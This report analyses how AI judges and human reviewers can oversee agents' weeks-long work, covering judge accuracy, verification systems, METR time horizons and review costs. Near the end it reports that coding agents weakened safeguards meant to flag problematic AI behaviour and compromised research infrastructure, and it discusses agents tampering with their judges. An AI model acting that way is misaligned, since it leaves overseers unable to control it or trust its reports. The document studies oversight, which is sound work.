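With the first set of instructions in the published results, which already told it to run tests, the evaluator picked the best program 57.9% of the time. Accuracy rose to 67.4% after the team addressed the other three faults, then fell to 59.6% when they added even more detailed rules. A random choice among four programs would be right about 25% of the time, or slightly more often for tasks with fewer candidates.

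With about 100 tasks, chance alone can easily move these figures by 5 points. What appears to be the same Qwen model scored 67.4% in this experiment and 62.6% in the next one, with the same instructions. The evaluator's picks did not get closer to the best program either. On the hidden tests, which are scored from 0 to 1, the program it picked averaged 0.086 below the best one with the first instructions and 0.089 below with the best instructions.

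The choice of model made a larger difference. With identical instructions, DeepSeek V4 Pro picked the best program 54.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 picked it 70.4%, with two Qwen models in between. Opus also had the smallest loss when it chose wrongly, at 0.052. One of the Qwen models came close to Opus on average, but its accuracy varied by as much as 10 points from run to run.

Picking the best of four programs is easier than deciding whether any of them is good enough. The evaluator's instructions defined a score of 8 as a pass, but the 139 programs that Opus passed averaged only 0.615 on the hidden tests. Raising the threshold to 10 left 30 programs, which averaged 0.721. A company that relied on this evaluator to approve its billing system could end up with one that failed many of its tests. The evaluator is more useful for training, where developers can discard doubtful examples.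 In one experiment, a model trained on work that the evaluator had passed scored 23.5 on a later test, compared with 21.6 for a model trained on a random sample of the same size.

The team did not report results by program size, so the experiment shows how well judges handle large programs but not whether they do worse as programs grow.

### Checking claims against the evidence

Reports and spreadsheets have no test suite, so a judge has to look for evidence in the files the agent worked from. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this by comparing ten attempts at the same task. The same AI model makes and checks the attempts, without seeing correct answers or scoring guides.

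Suppose the task is to find a company's revenue for the 2025 financial year. Two attempts use a draft report and give 100 million dollars, while a third uses the final report and gives 120 million dollars. One copy of the model, the "disagreement resolver", looks for evidence of which figure is right and finds in the version history that the final report replaced the draft. A separate copy, the "consensus challenger", questions what all the attempts agree on and finds in the source that the amounts are in euros. A third copy reads both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and corrects it to 120 million euros.

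Majority voting would have chosen the wrong amount and the wrong currency, and such errors are common in the data. Zhang and colleagues examined 1,692 claims from business and legal tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 had attempted ten times each. The attempts disagreed on 775 of the claims. At least one attempt was right on 74% of those disputed claims, but the most common answer was right on only 47%.

The researchers tested the system on five sets of office and software tasks, with two models:

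| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| An average single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote among ten | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| The same model with access to the files, but no set procedure | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and correcting | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| The best of the ten attempts, if one could always identify it | 62.7 | 63.1 |

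VeriHarness beat the other methods, but its choices achieved less than a third of the improvement that perfect choices would have. Access to the files alone produced about half of VeriHarness's gain. The rest came from its procedure and a library of written checks, such as whether a growth rate covers the years in its label.

Checking and choosing cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Claude, and making the corrections cost about three times as much as choosing. The ten attempts were an additional cost of around $40, since Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each. For a three-week job, the attempts would be the main expense. If one attempt at the billing system costs as much as 6 hours of an engineer's time, nine more cost as much as 54 hours, while an engineer could check a single version in 12. Ten attempts make sense when agents are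 very cheap or an error would be very expensive.

### Do judges make the same mistakes as agents?

Zhang and colleagues offer several reasons why a model can catch its own errors. It can see alternatives in the other attempts that it did not consider the first time, and it can concentrate on one claim instead of the whole task. It can also look up evidence that it had no reason to look for earlier. None of this helps if the model never questions the claim.

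The ten attempts directly measure such blind spots. All ten agreed on 917 of the 1,692 claims, and 34% of those shared answers were wrong, including points that every attempt had left out. If each attempt had a one-in-three chance of being wrong on any claim, and their mistakes were independent, all ten would be wrong on only about one claim in 59,000. Ten matching answers from the same model are therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent answers would be.

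When all the attempts at a task gave the same answer, VeriHarness's choice scored only 0.6 points above the average attempt, compared with 6.1 points when they disagreed. The challenger never overturned a claim that all ten attempts had right. But in about 70% of the shared errors it missed, it had checked a correct intermediate result, and the mistake came in a later step.

The system improved when Zhang and colleagues let Claude revise the library of checks after seeing which of its verdicts on practice tasks were wrong. When the library started empty, these revisions raised scores on new tasks by 11.0 points in one set and 5.7 in another. One lesson Claude added was not to treat its own recalculation as confirmation just because it matched the earlier attempts. But this method requires someone to score the practice tasks, which is hard to arrange for work that nobody else can check.

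The evidence is mixed on how much it helps to use a judge from another developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more similar errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between language models and a different type of judge from other vendors. Some of that correlation may come from ambiguous scoring guides, which can mislead any judge.

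In contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that three leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made mostly different mistakes. Their errors overlapped by 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. One of the models, GPT-5.4, was unusually strict about code and often treated optional conditions as requirements.

Even independent judges sometimes err on the same item by chance. If two judges each err independently on 20% of items, both are wrong on 4% and at least one is wrong on 36%, an overlap of 11%. If each errs on 30%, the overlap is about 18%. The measured figures may therefore be close to what independent judges would produce, though that depends on the judges' error rates. This is good news for companies that combine judges, at least when the judges work from a detailed scoring guide.

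These studies mostly compare judges with each other. For oversight, it matters more how often a judge accepts the agent's particular mistakes. In their dependability study, Wang and colleagues recommend measuring this directly, because a judge's overall accuracy can hide it. Even two different models will approve the same wrong invoice if both rely on the same outdated price list.

### Why accepted work becomes less trustworthy

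Because agents fail more often on longer tasks, the work that a judge accepts becomes less trustworthy even if the judge's error rates stay the same. A formula shows by how much. Let *s* be the share of jobs that an agent does well, *a* the share of good work that the judge accepts, and *b* its false acceptance rate. Good work that the judge accepts makes up *as* of all jobs, and bad work that it accepts makes up *b*(1 − *s*). The share of accepted work that is good is therefore

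*as* / (*as* + *b*(1 − *s*))

An AI judge might accept 90% of good work and 10% of bad work. If half of 1,000 jobs are good, it accepts 450 good jobs and 50 bad ones, so 90% of what it accepts is good. If only 100 of the jobs are good, it accepts 90 good ones and 90 bad ones, so half of what it accepts is good.

To see the effect of task length, suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of 40 hours and its success follows METR's curve with *β* equal to 1:

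| Task length | Agent succeeds | Accepted work that is good |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 80% | 97% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 90% |
| 120 hours | 25% | 75% |
| 360 hours | 10% | 50% |

On this curve, each doubling of task length halves the ratio of good to bad work among the jobs the judge accepts. To keep 90% of accepted work good at 360 hours, the judge would have to cut its false acceptance rate from 10% to 1.1%. The problem depends on the task's length relative to the agent's ability, so it eases if agents improve. An agent that succeeds at 80% of 360-hour jobs would bring the share of accepted work that is good back to 97%, provided its failures are no harder to spot.

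The same thing happened in the desktop runs that Andrade and colleagues studied, even though their judges accepted a smaller share of failures as runs got longer. According to the formula, 66% of the accepted runs with at most ten steps were good, compared with only about 11% of the accepted runs with more than 30 steps, because so few of the longer runs had succeeded.

A second judge can restore much of the lost trust if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. For the 360-hour jobs, if both judges have the same error rates and the company accepts only work that both approve, 90% of the accepted work will be good, though the two judges together will reject 19% of the good work. But if their mistakes overlap, so that the second judge approves 60% of the bad work that the first one let through (an invented figure), only 60% of the accepted work will be good.

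The judge's rejections, however, become more reliable as success gets rarer. When only 100 in 1,000 jobs are good, only ten of the 820 it rejects are good. A company could therefore discard those 820 and have people check the remaining 180. They would find 90 of the 100 good jobs while checking less than a fifth of the work, although each check could take an engineer many hours.

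## What growing task length implies for overseeing weeks-long work

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 50% time horizon was about a working week for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in METR's November update, and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow from 40 hours to 160, or four working weeks, in about seven months, and tenfold in a year.

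This is faster than informed people expected at the start of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls a January forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. *METR Time Horizons* (early 2026) put the current pace at tenfold a year but predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing spending. The November figure is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not started by then.

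### How far to trust the trend

METR has very few weeks-long tasks that people have been timed on. When it enlarged its task suite in January 2026, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but people had been timed on only five of the 31, and experts estimated how long the rest would take. Faisal reports that the human times in the November suite are also mostly estimates.

Money is one reason. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) writes that METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Four attempts, about METR's usual number, would cost at least $32,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take the work, since some would have to leave their jobs to do it.

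With so few long tasks, each one has a large effect on the result. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The doubling time also depends on which tasks and models are included. For models released since 2023, it was 165 days with METR's old suite and 131 days with the January suite. For models released since 2024, the January suite gives 89 days. Going from 40 hours to 160 requires two doublings, which would take about six to eleven months at these rates.

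The trend is more robust than the horizons. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way, so November's figure could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. But at one doubling every 3.6 months, an error of that size changes the date at which agents reach any given length by only about four months, which is tolerable for a company planning its oversight.

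The trend might also be biased. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest programmers, the recorded times understate how long those tasks are relative to the others, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### What OpenAI sees in its own research

OpenAI has published success rates for the tasks that its researchers give to agents. They are much lower than METR's horizon would suggest. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures from the company's November report, for tasks that agents completed without human help:

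| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents may not explain the whole rise. Success also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. These figures cover tasks of all lengths, so the gap may be due to the coding tasks being longer.

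OpenAI's earlier report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how numbers like these are produced. An AI classifier decided whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. So OpenAI was already relying on AI to measure how well its agents work, and the measure left out the work that was hardest to check. OpenAI has since updated its method.

The September report also announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction is important because, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. A researcher who corrects an agent partway through is doing some of the checking before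 the work is finished, and a measurement of how long she spends reviewing the finished work would miss that time.

Researchers also supervise several agents at once. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day in October, and that more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running together at their daily peak. In interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". Yet in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that agents still save more time than supervising them takes for the tasks researchers now delegate.

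### Does real work lag behind the benchmark?

Naam argues from this data that the best-known charts of AI progress are misleading. The 80% horizons behind his ratios of 41 and 33 are, according to Faisal, about nine minutes for Google's internal work and 16 minutes, after an adjustment, for OpenAI's. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, implied horizons more than 100 times as long. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than in either projection.

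He attributes the gap to the benchmarks' bias toward tasks that a program can score. That is plausible, but the size of the gap depends a lot on choosing 80%.

OpenAI's two October figures give a rough curve of METR's form if each band is treated as a single task length at its geometric middle. The curve has a *β* of about 0.66 and reaches 80% at 16 minutes, matching Naam's adjusted figure, and 50% at about 2.2 hours. The same calculation for March gives 13 minutes at 80% and 51 minutes at 50%. So in seven months the 80% horizon hardly moved, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6 times, doubling about every five months. Agents became much better at the longer tasks but only slightly more dependable on the short ones. The curve is crude because it rests on two points, and the change in what researchers delegate affects both ends of it.

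At 50% success, then, METR's 40-hour working week is about 18 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. Part of that gap may come from whose hours are counted. METR's times are for people new to a project, and newcomers to METR's own code took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, 40 of METR's hours could correspond to between 2.2 and 8 of OpenAI's. Nobody has timed both groups on the same long tasks, so this range is a guess.

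One of the three objections Naam records to his argument is that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks, may not be the right measure. He used it to infer what METR's horizons would be for the models in question. A better conversion could change his ratios, but his own would have to be wrong by far more than ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 to close the gap, since correcting for an error of that size would still leave OpenAI's ratio at 14.

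Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam had little Anthropic data to use, and blames the company for not publishing it. Anthropic has instead published an index of how much of its AI research and development work Claude leads. The Rundown AI reports that this share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Some of the ratings came from Claude itself.

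The last objection is that employees sometimes ask for things nobody could do, while benchmark designers remove such tasks. If a fifth of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible (an invented figure), the success rates on the rest would be 57.5% and 43.75%, and the 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to about 44, which is a large increase but far less than a factor of 33.

Agents probably succeed less often at real jobs than at benchmark tasks of the same length, though nobody can say with much confidence how large the gap is. More failures would leave reviewers with more bad work to catch, so the gap doesn't make oversight easier.

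### How much review would longer tasks need?

Suppose that the hours needed to review a job follow the formula

*V* = 0.25 × *h*^*a*

so that a one-hour task takes 15 minutes to review, and the exponent *a* decides how fast that grows. If *a* is 1, review always takes a quarter of the time the task would take a person. If *a* is less than 1, review gets relatively cheaper as tasks get longer, as the optimists expect. If *a* is more than 1, it gets relatively dearer.

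| *a* | Review of a 40-hour task | Review of a 160-hour task | Share of the 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 hours | 3.2 hours | 2% |
| 1 | 10 hours | 40 hours | 25% |
| 1.2 | 21 hours | 110 hours | 69% |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured *a*, and both the 0.25 and the form of the equation are assumptions. But the table shows how much review time depends on *a*. One full-time reviewer can handle about a dozen month-long jobs a week in the first row, but needs almost three weeks for a single job in the last. If *a* is 1.2, reviewing a task takes as long as doing it once the task reaches 1,024 hours, about half a working year. At METR's pace, agents would reach tasks of that length about 17 months after passing 40 hours.

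A company that keeps assigning the same number of jobs, each as long as agents can manage, would need about 3 times as many review hours after a year if *a* is 0.5, 10 times as many if it is 1, and 16 times as many if it is 1.2. If it instead keeps the total amount of work fixed and assigns it in longer jobs, its review hours would fall by two thirds, stay the same, or rise by 60% for the same values of *a*. OpenAI's experience suggests that the total will not stay fixed. Its agents' running time rose from about 3.1 workdays per human workday in mid-August to 5.7 in October.

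A fixed ratio of review to work is already hard to maintain at that October figure, which comes to about 46 hours of agent work a day for each researcher. Even if agents did only as much in an hour as a person does, reviewing a quarter of their work would take more than 11 hours a day. Agents spend some of their time waiting for experiments, and much of what they do on the way to a result needs no separate review. Even so, OpenAI's researchers are probably reviewing much less than a quarter of what their agents do.

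The exponent *a* probably differs between kinds of work. It is close to zero when a finished set of tests, like MirrorCode's, checks the work. It should be around 1 when a reviewer reads code line by line, and higher when she has to consider how every part affects every other. To measure it, researchers could plant known defects in finished jobs of 10, 40 and 160 hours and record how long reviewers need to find, say, nine in ten of them. The experiment would have to be large, because between 40 and 160 hours review time grows by a factor of 4 if *a* is 1 and 5.3 if *a* is 1.2, and that difference would be hard to detect if reviewers differ in speed by a factor of two.

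#### When delegating stops saving time

The table counts one review per job, but agents fail at many long jobs, and a reviewer has to look at the failures too. If a share *s* of the jobs is good and she examines every one in full, she spends *V*/*s* hours for each good job she gets. Leaving aside what the agent costs, delegating saves human time only if that is less than *h*, the time a person would have needed to do the job. This is the same as

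*V*/*h* < *s*

So the share of a task's length that goes on review has to be smaller than the agent's success rate.

If *a* is 1, *V*/*h* is always 25%. On METR's curve with *β* equal to 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has a 25% success rate at 120 hours, and delegating anything longer would waste the company's time. On the rough curve for OpenAI's own tasks, the limit is about 12 hours. If *a* is 1.2, even the agent on METR's curve stops being worth using at a little under 40 hours. If *a* is 0.5, neither agent comes close to its limit on jobs of a few weeks.

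The disagreement over Naam's critique affects whether a company can usefully delegate long jobs. If benchmark horizons carry over to real work, a company could delegate three-week jobs and still benefit if review took a quarter of the task's length. If OpenAI's figures are the better guide, it could not, unless review became much faster. The calculation somewhat understates the benefit of delegating, because some failures are obvious within minutes and an agent can often repair work that a reviewer sends back. But it also assumes that the reviewer never accepts bad work, which overstates the benefit.

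### What AI judges change

AI judges remove the limit that human hours place on review. A judge can read a trajectory of several million tokens overnight, and a company can run a hundred judges at once. According to The Rundown AI, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. If judges used as much computing as the agents they check, the total would be $4,800 a day. For a company that values the agents' work highly, doubling the bill is easier than hiring enough people to review the work.

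The saving does not last if people keep a fixed share of the review. Suppose judges take over nine tenths of it and refer the rest to a person, cutting human review hours to a tenth of what they were. If the company keeps the number of jobs constant while task length grows tenfold a year, those hours return to their old level after about two years if *a* is 0.5, one year if *a* is 1, and ten months if *a* is 1.2. To keep human hours at the reduced level with *a* equal to 1, judges would have to handle 99% of the review a year later and 99.9% a year after that. With each increase, people see a smaller part of the work and oversight depends more on how well the judges review it.

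#### Who checks the judge?

The obvious way to find out how often a judge accepts bad work is to have people thoroughly check some of the jobs it accepted. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten accepted jobs is bad, they would have to check 29 chosen at random and find nothing wrong. If one in ten were bad, the chance of finding none in 29 would be 0.9^29, or just under 5%. If they find a bad job in the sample, they need to check more.

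Such an audit takes 58 hours for one-day jobs that each need two hours of review. For 160-hour jobs, it takes about 90 hours if *a* is 0.5, but 1,160 if *a* is 1 and 3,200 if *a* is 1.2. The result applies only to the pair of models the company tested. Cotra notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If the audit took 1,160 hours, three people working full time would barely finish auditing the judge's verdicts on one agent before the next agent came out.

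Planting defects takes less work, because the person who plants them knows where they are and nobody has to search for them. The company takes a few jobs that people have already checked, has someone insert defects, and counts how many the judge catches. But an agent's own mistakes may look nothing like the planted ones, especially mistakes that come from misreading what the company wanted.

A third possibility is to measure judges on short jobs, where thorough checking is practical, and extrapolate to long ones. This requires judges' error rates to change fairly predictably with length. METR wrote in its autumn 2025 progress report that it aimed to establish scaling laws for automated monitors, which would predict how well a monitor works from quantities such as its size. If such laws held for jobs of one to 40 hours, there would be some reason to trust them at 160 hours. But a judge's accuracy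 might still collapse at a length that nobody had tested, as agents' success did in the HORIZON experiments.

Adding a second judge does not end the regress, since someone has to measure how often the two go wrong together.

All of this assumes that the agent does not tamper with the judge. According to EconoTimes, an OpenAI incident report from October found that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A judge that was 95% accurate in a test may offer no protection if the agent it oversees can edit its instructions or switch it off. Tampering is especially hard to prevent when agents work on AI research, because the code they are asked to improve may include the monitoring software.

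OpenAI acknowledged in September that "more capable systems can become harder to monitor". It had already had to act on that worry in July, when it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI shut down the service in which models trained and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. People could still stop the work, which good oversight requires, but the pause came after the damage, and a weeks-long run gives an agent more time to act before anyone checks.

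### When AI-based oversight of long work is feasible

An AI judge can take over most of the checking of weeks-long work if five conditions hold:

1. Someone other than the agent has settled what counts as good work, in a form that the judge can apply. Otherwise the judge has to guess what the company wanted, and may guess the same as the agent.
2. The human part of the review grows much more slowly than the task. In practice this means that the work comes with tests, proofs or narrow interfaces, so that people don't have to read all of it.
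3. The agent cannot alter the judge or the logs, and cannot take irreversible actions without approval.
4. People have measured how often the judge accepts this agent's bad work, on jobs of nearly the same length, and repeat the measurement when either model changes.
5. The agent succeeds often enough, given the judge's error rate, for most of the accepted work to be good.

The last two conditions can trade off against each other. A judge that almost never accepts bad work (a proof checker is the extreme case) can be used with an agent that usually fails.

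That is why formal mathematics meets the conditions best. Once Lean accepts a proof, it doesn't matter how many failed attempts came before, or whether the work took an agent an hour or a month. Informal proofs lack that check. OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated results on 6 October, some with formal versions. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. Lean would have rejected a formal proof that relied on that error before anyone built on it.

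When an agent rebuilds an existing program, or makes one faster without changing its output, hidden tests like MirrorCode's can determine whether the output is right, and a sealed environment prevents the agent from damaging anything outside it. An AI judge is useful for assessing what the tests leave out, such as whether another engineer could maintain the code, but nobody has yet measured how well judges do this for programs of this size.

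An agent may monitor a training run for weeks, but a researcher can confirm each alarm it raises in minutes by looking at the same graphs. OpenAI's 79% success rate suggests that agents are fairly good at this monitoring. However, they raise no alarm for the problems they miss, so the second and fourth conditions hold only for the alarms they do raise. A company would have to plant faults in some runs to learn how many go unnoticed.

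New software is harder to check because the specification is incomplete and there is no original to compare against. Agents also succeeded only a quarter of the time on OpenAI's code for serving models, and at that rate even a fairly accurate judge could approve one bad job for every three good ones. A company can still use agents for long jobs of this kind if it splits the work at points where a person can try out what exists so far, instead of relying on a judge to approve three weeks of work at once.

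Most research strategy fails the first condition, however long the task. METR's staff found none of the agents' designs for new evaluations useful, and an AI judge has no better standard to apply than the agent had. More generally, Lee points out that goals change during work that lasts for weeks or months, and that colleagues often disagree afterwards about whether a person did it well. If companies can't settle that for their own employees, they have nothing to calibrate an AI judge with. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

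Access to live systems matters in all these categories. The Rundown AI retells an example from Anthropic that meets the third condition. Claude finds the fault in a broken data pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair, and then asks an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer makes one decision, when a mistake would start to matter. If the tests are reliable, she can make that decision as well after three weeks of agent work as after three hours.

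The billing system could be handled in a similar way. The agent would rewrite it inside a sealed copy, with a record of every permission it changed. The company would compare a year of invoices from the two systems, and an AI judge would sort the differences by cause. Someone from the finance office would read the sorted list, because she knows about the customers who pay quarterly. Then the company would run both systems side by side for a month before switching off the old one. The judge would do most of the reading, and the hours people spent would depend mainly on how many kinds of difference there were. If the company also asked the agent to invent a new pricing scheme, it couldn't use these checks to judge whether the scheme was a good idea.
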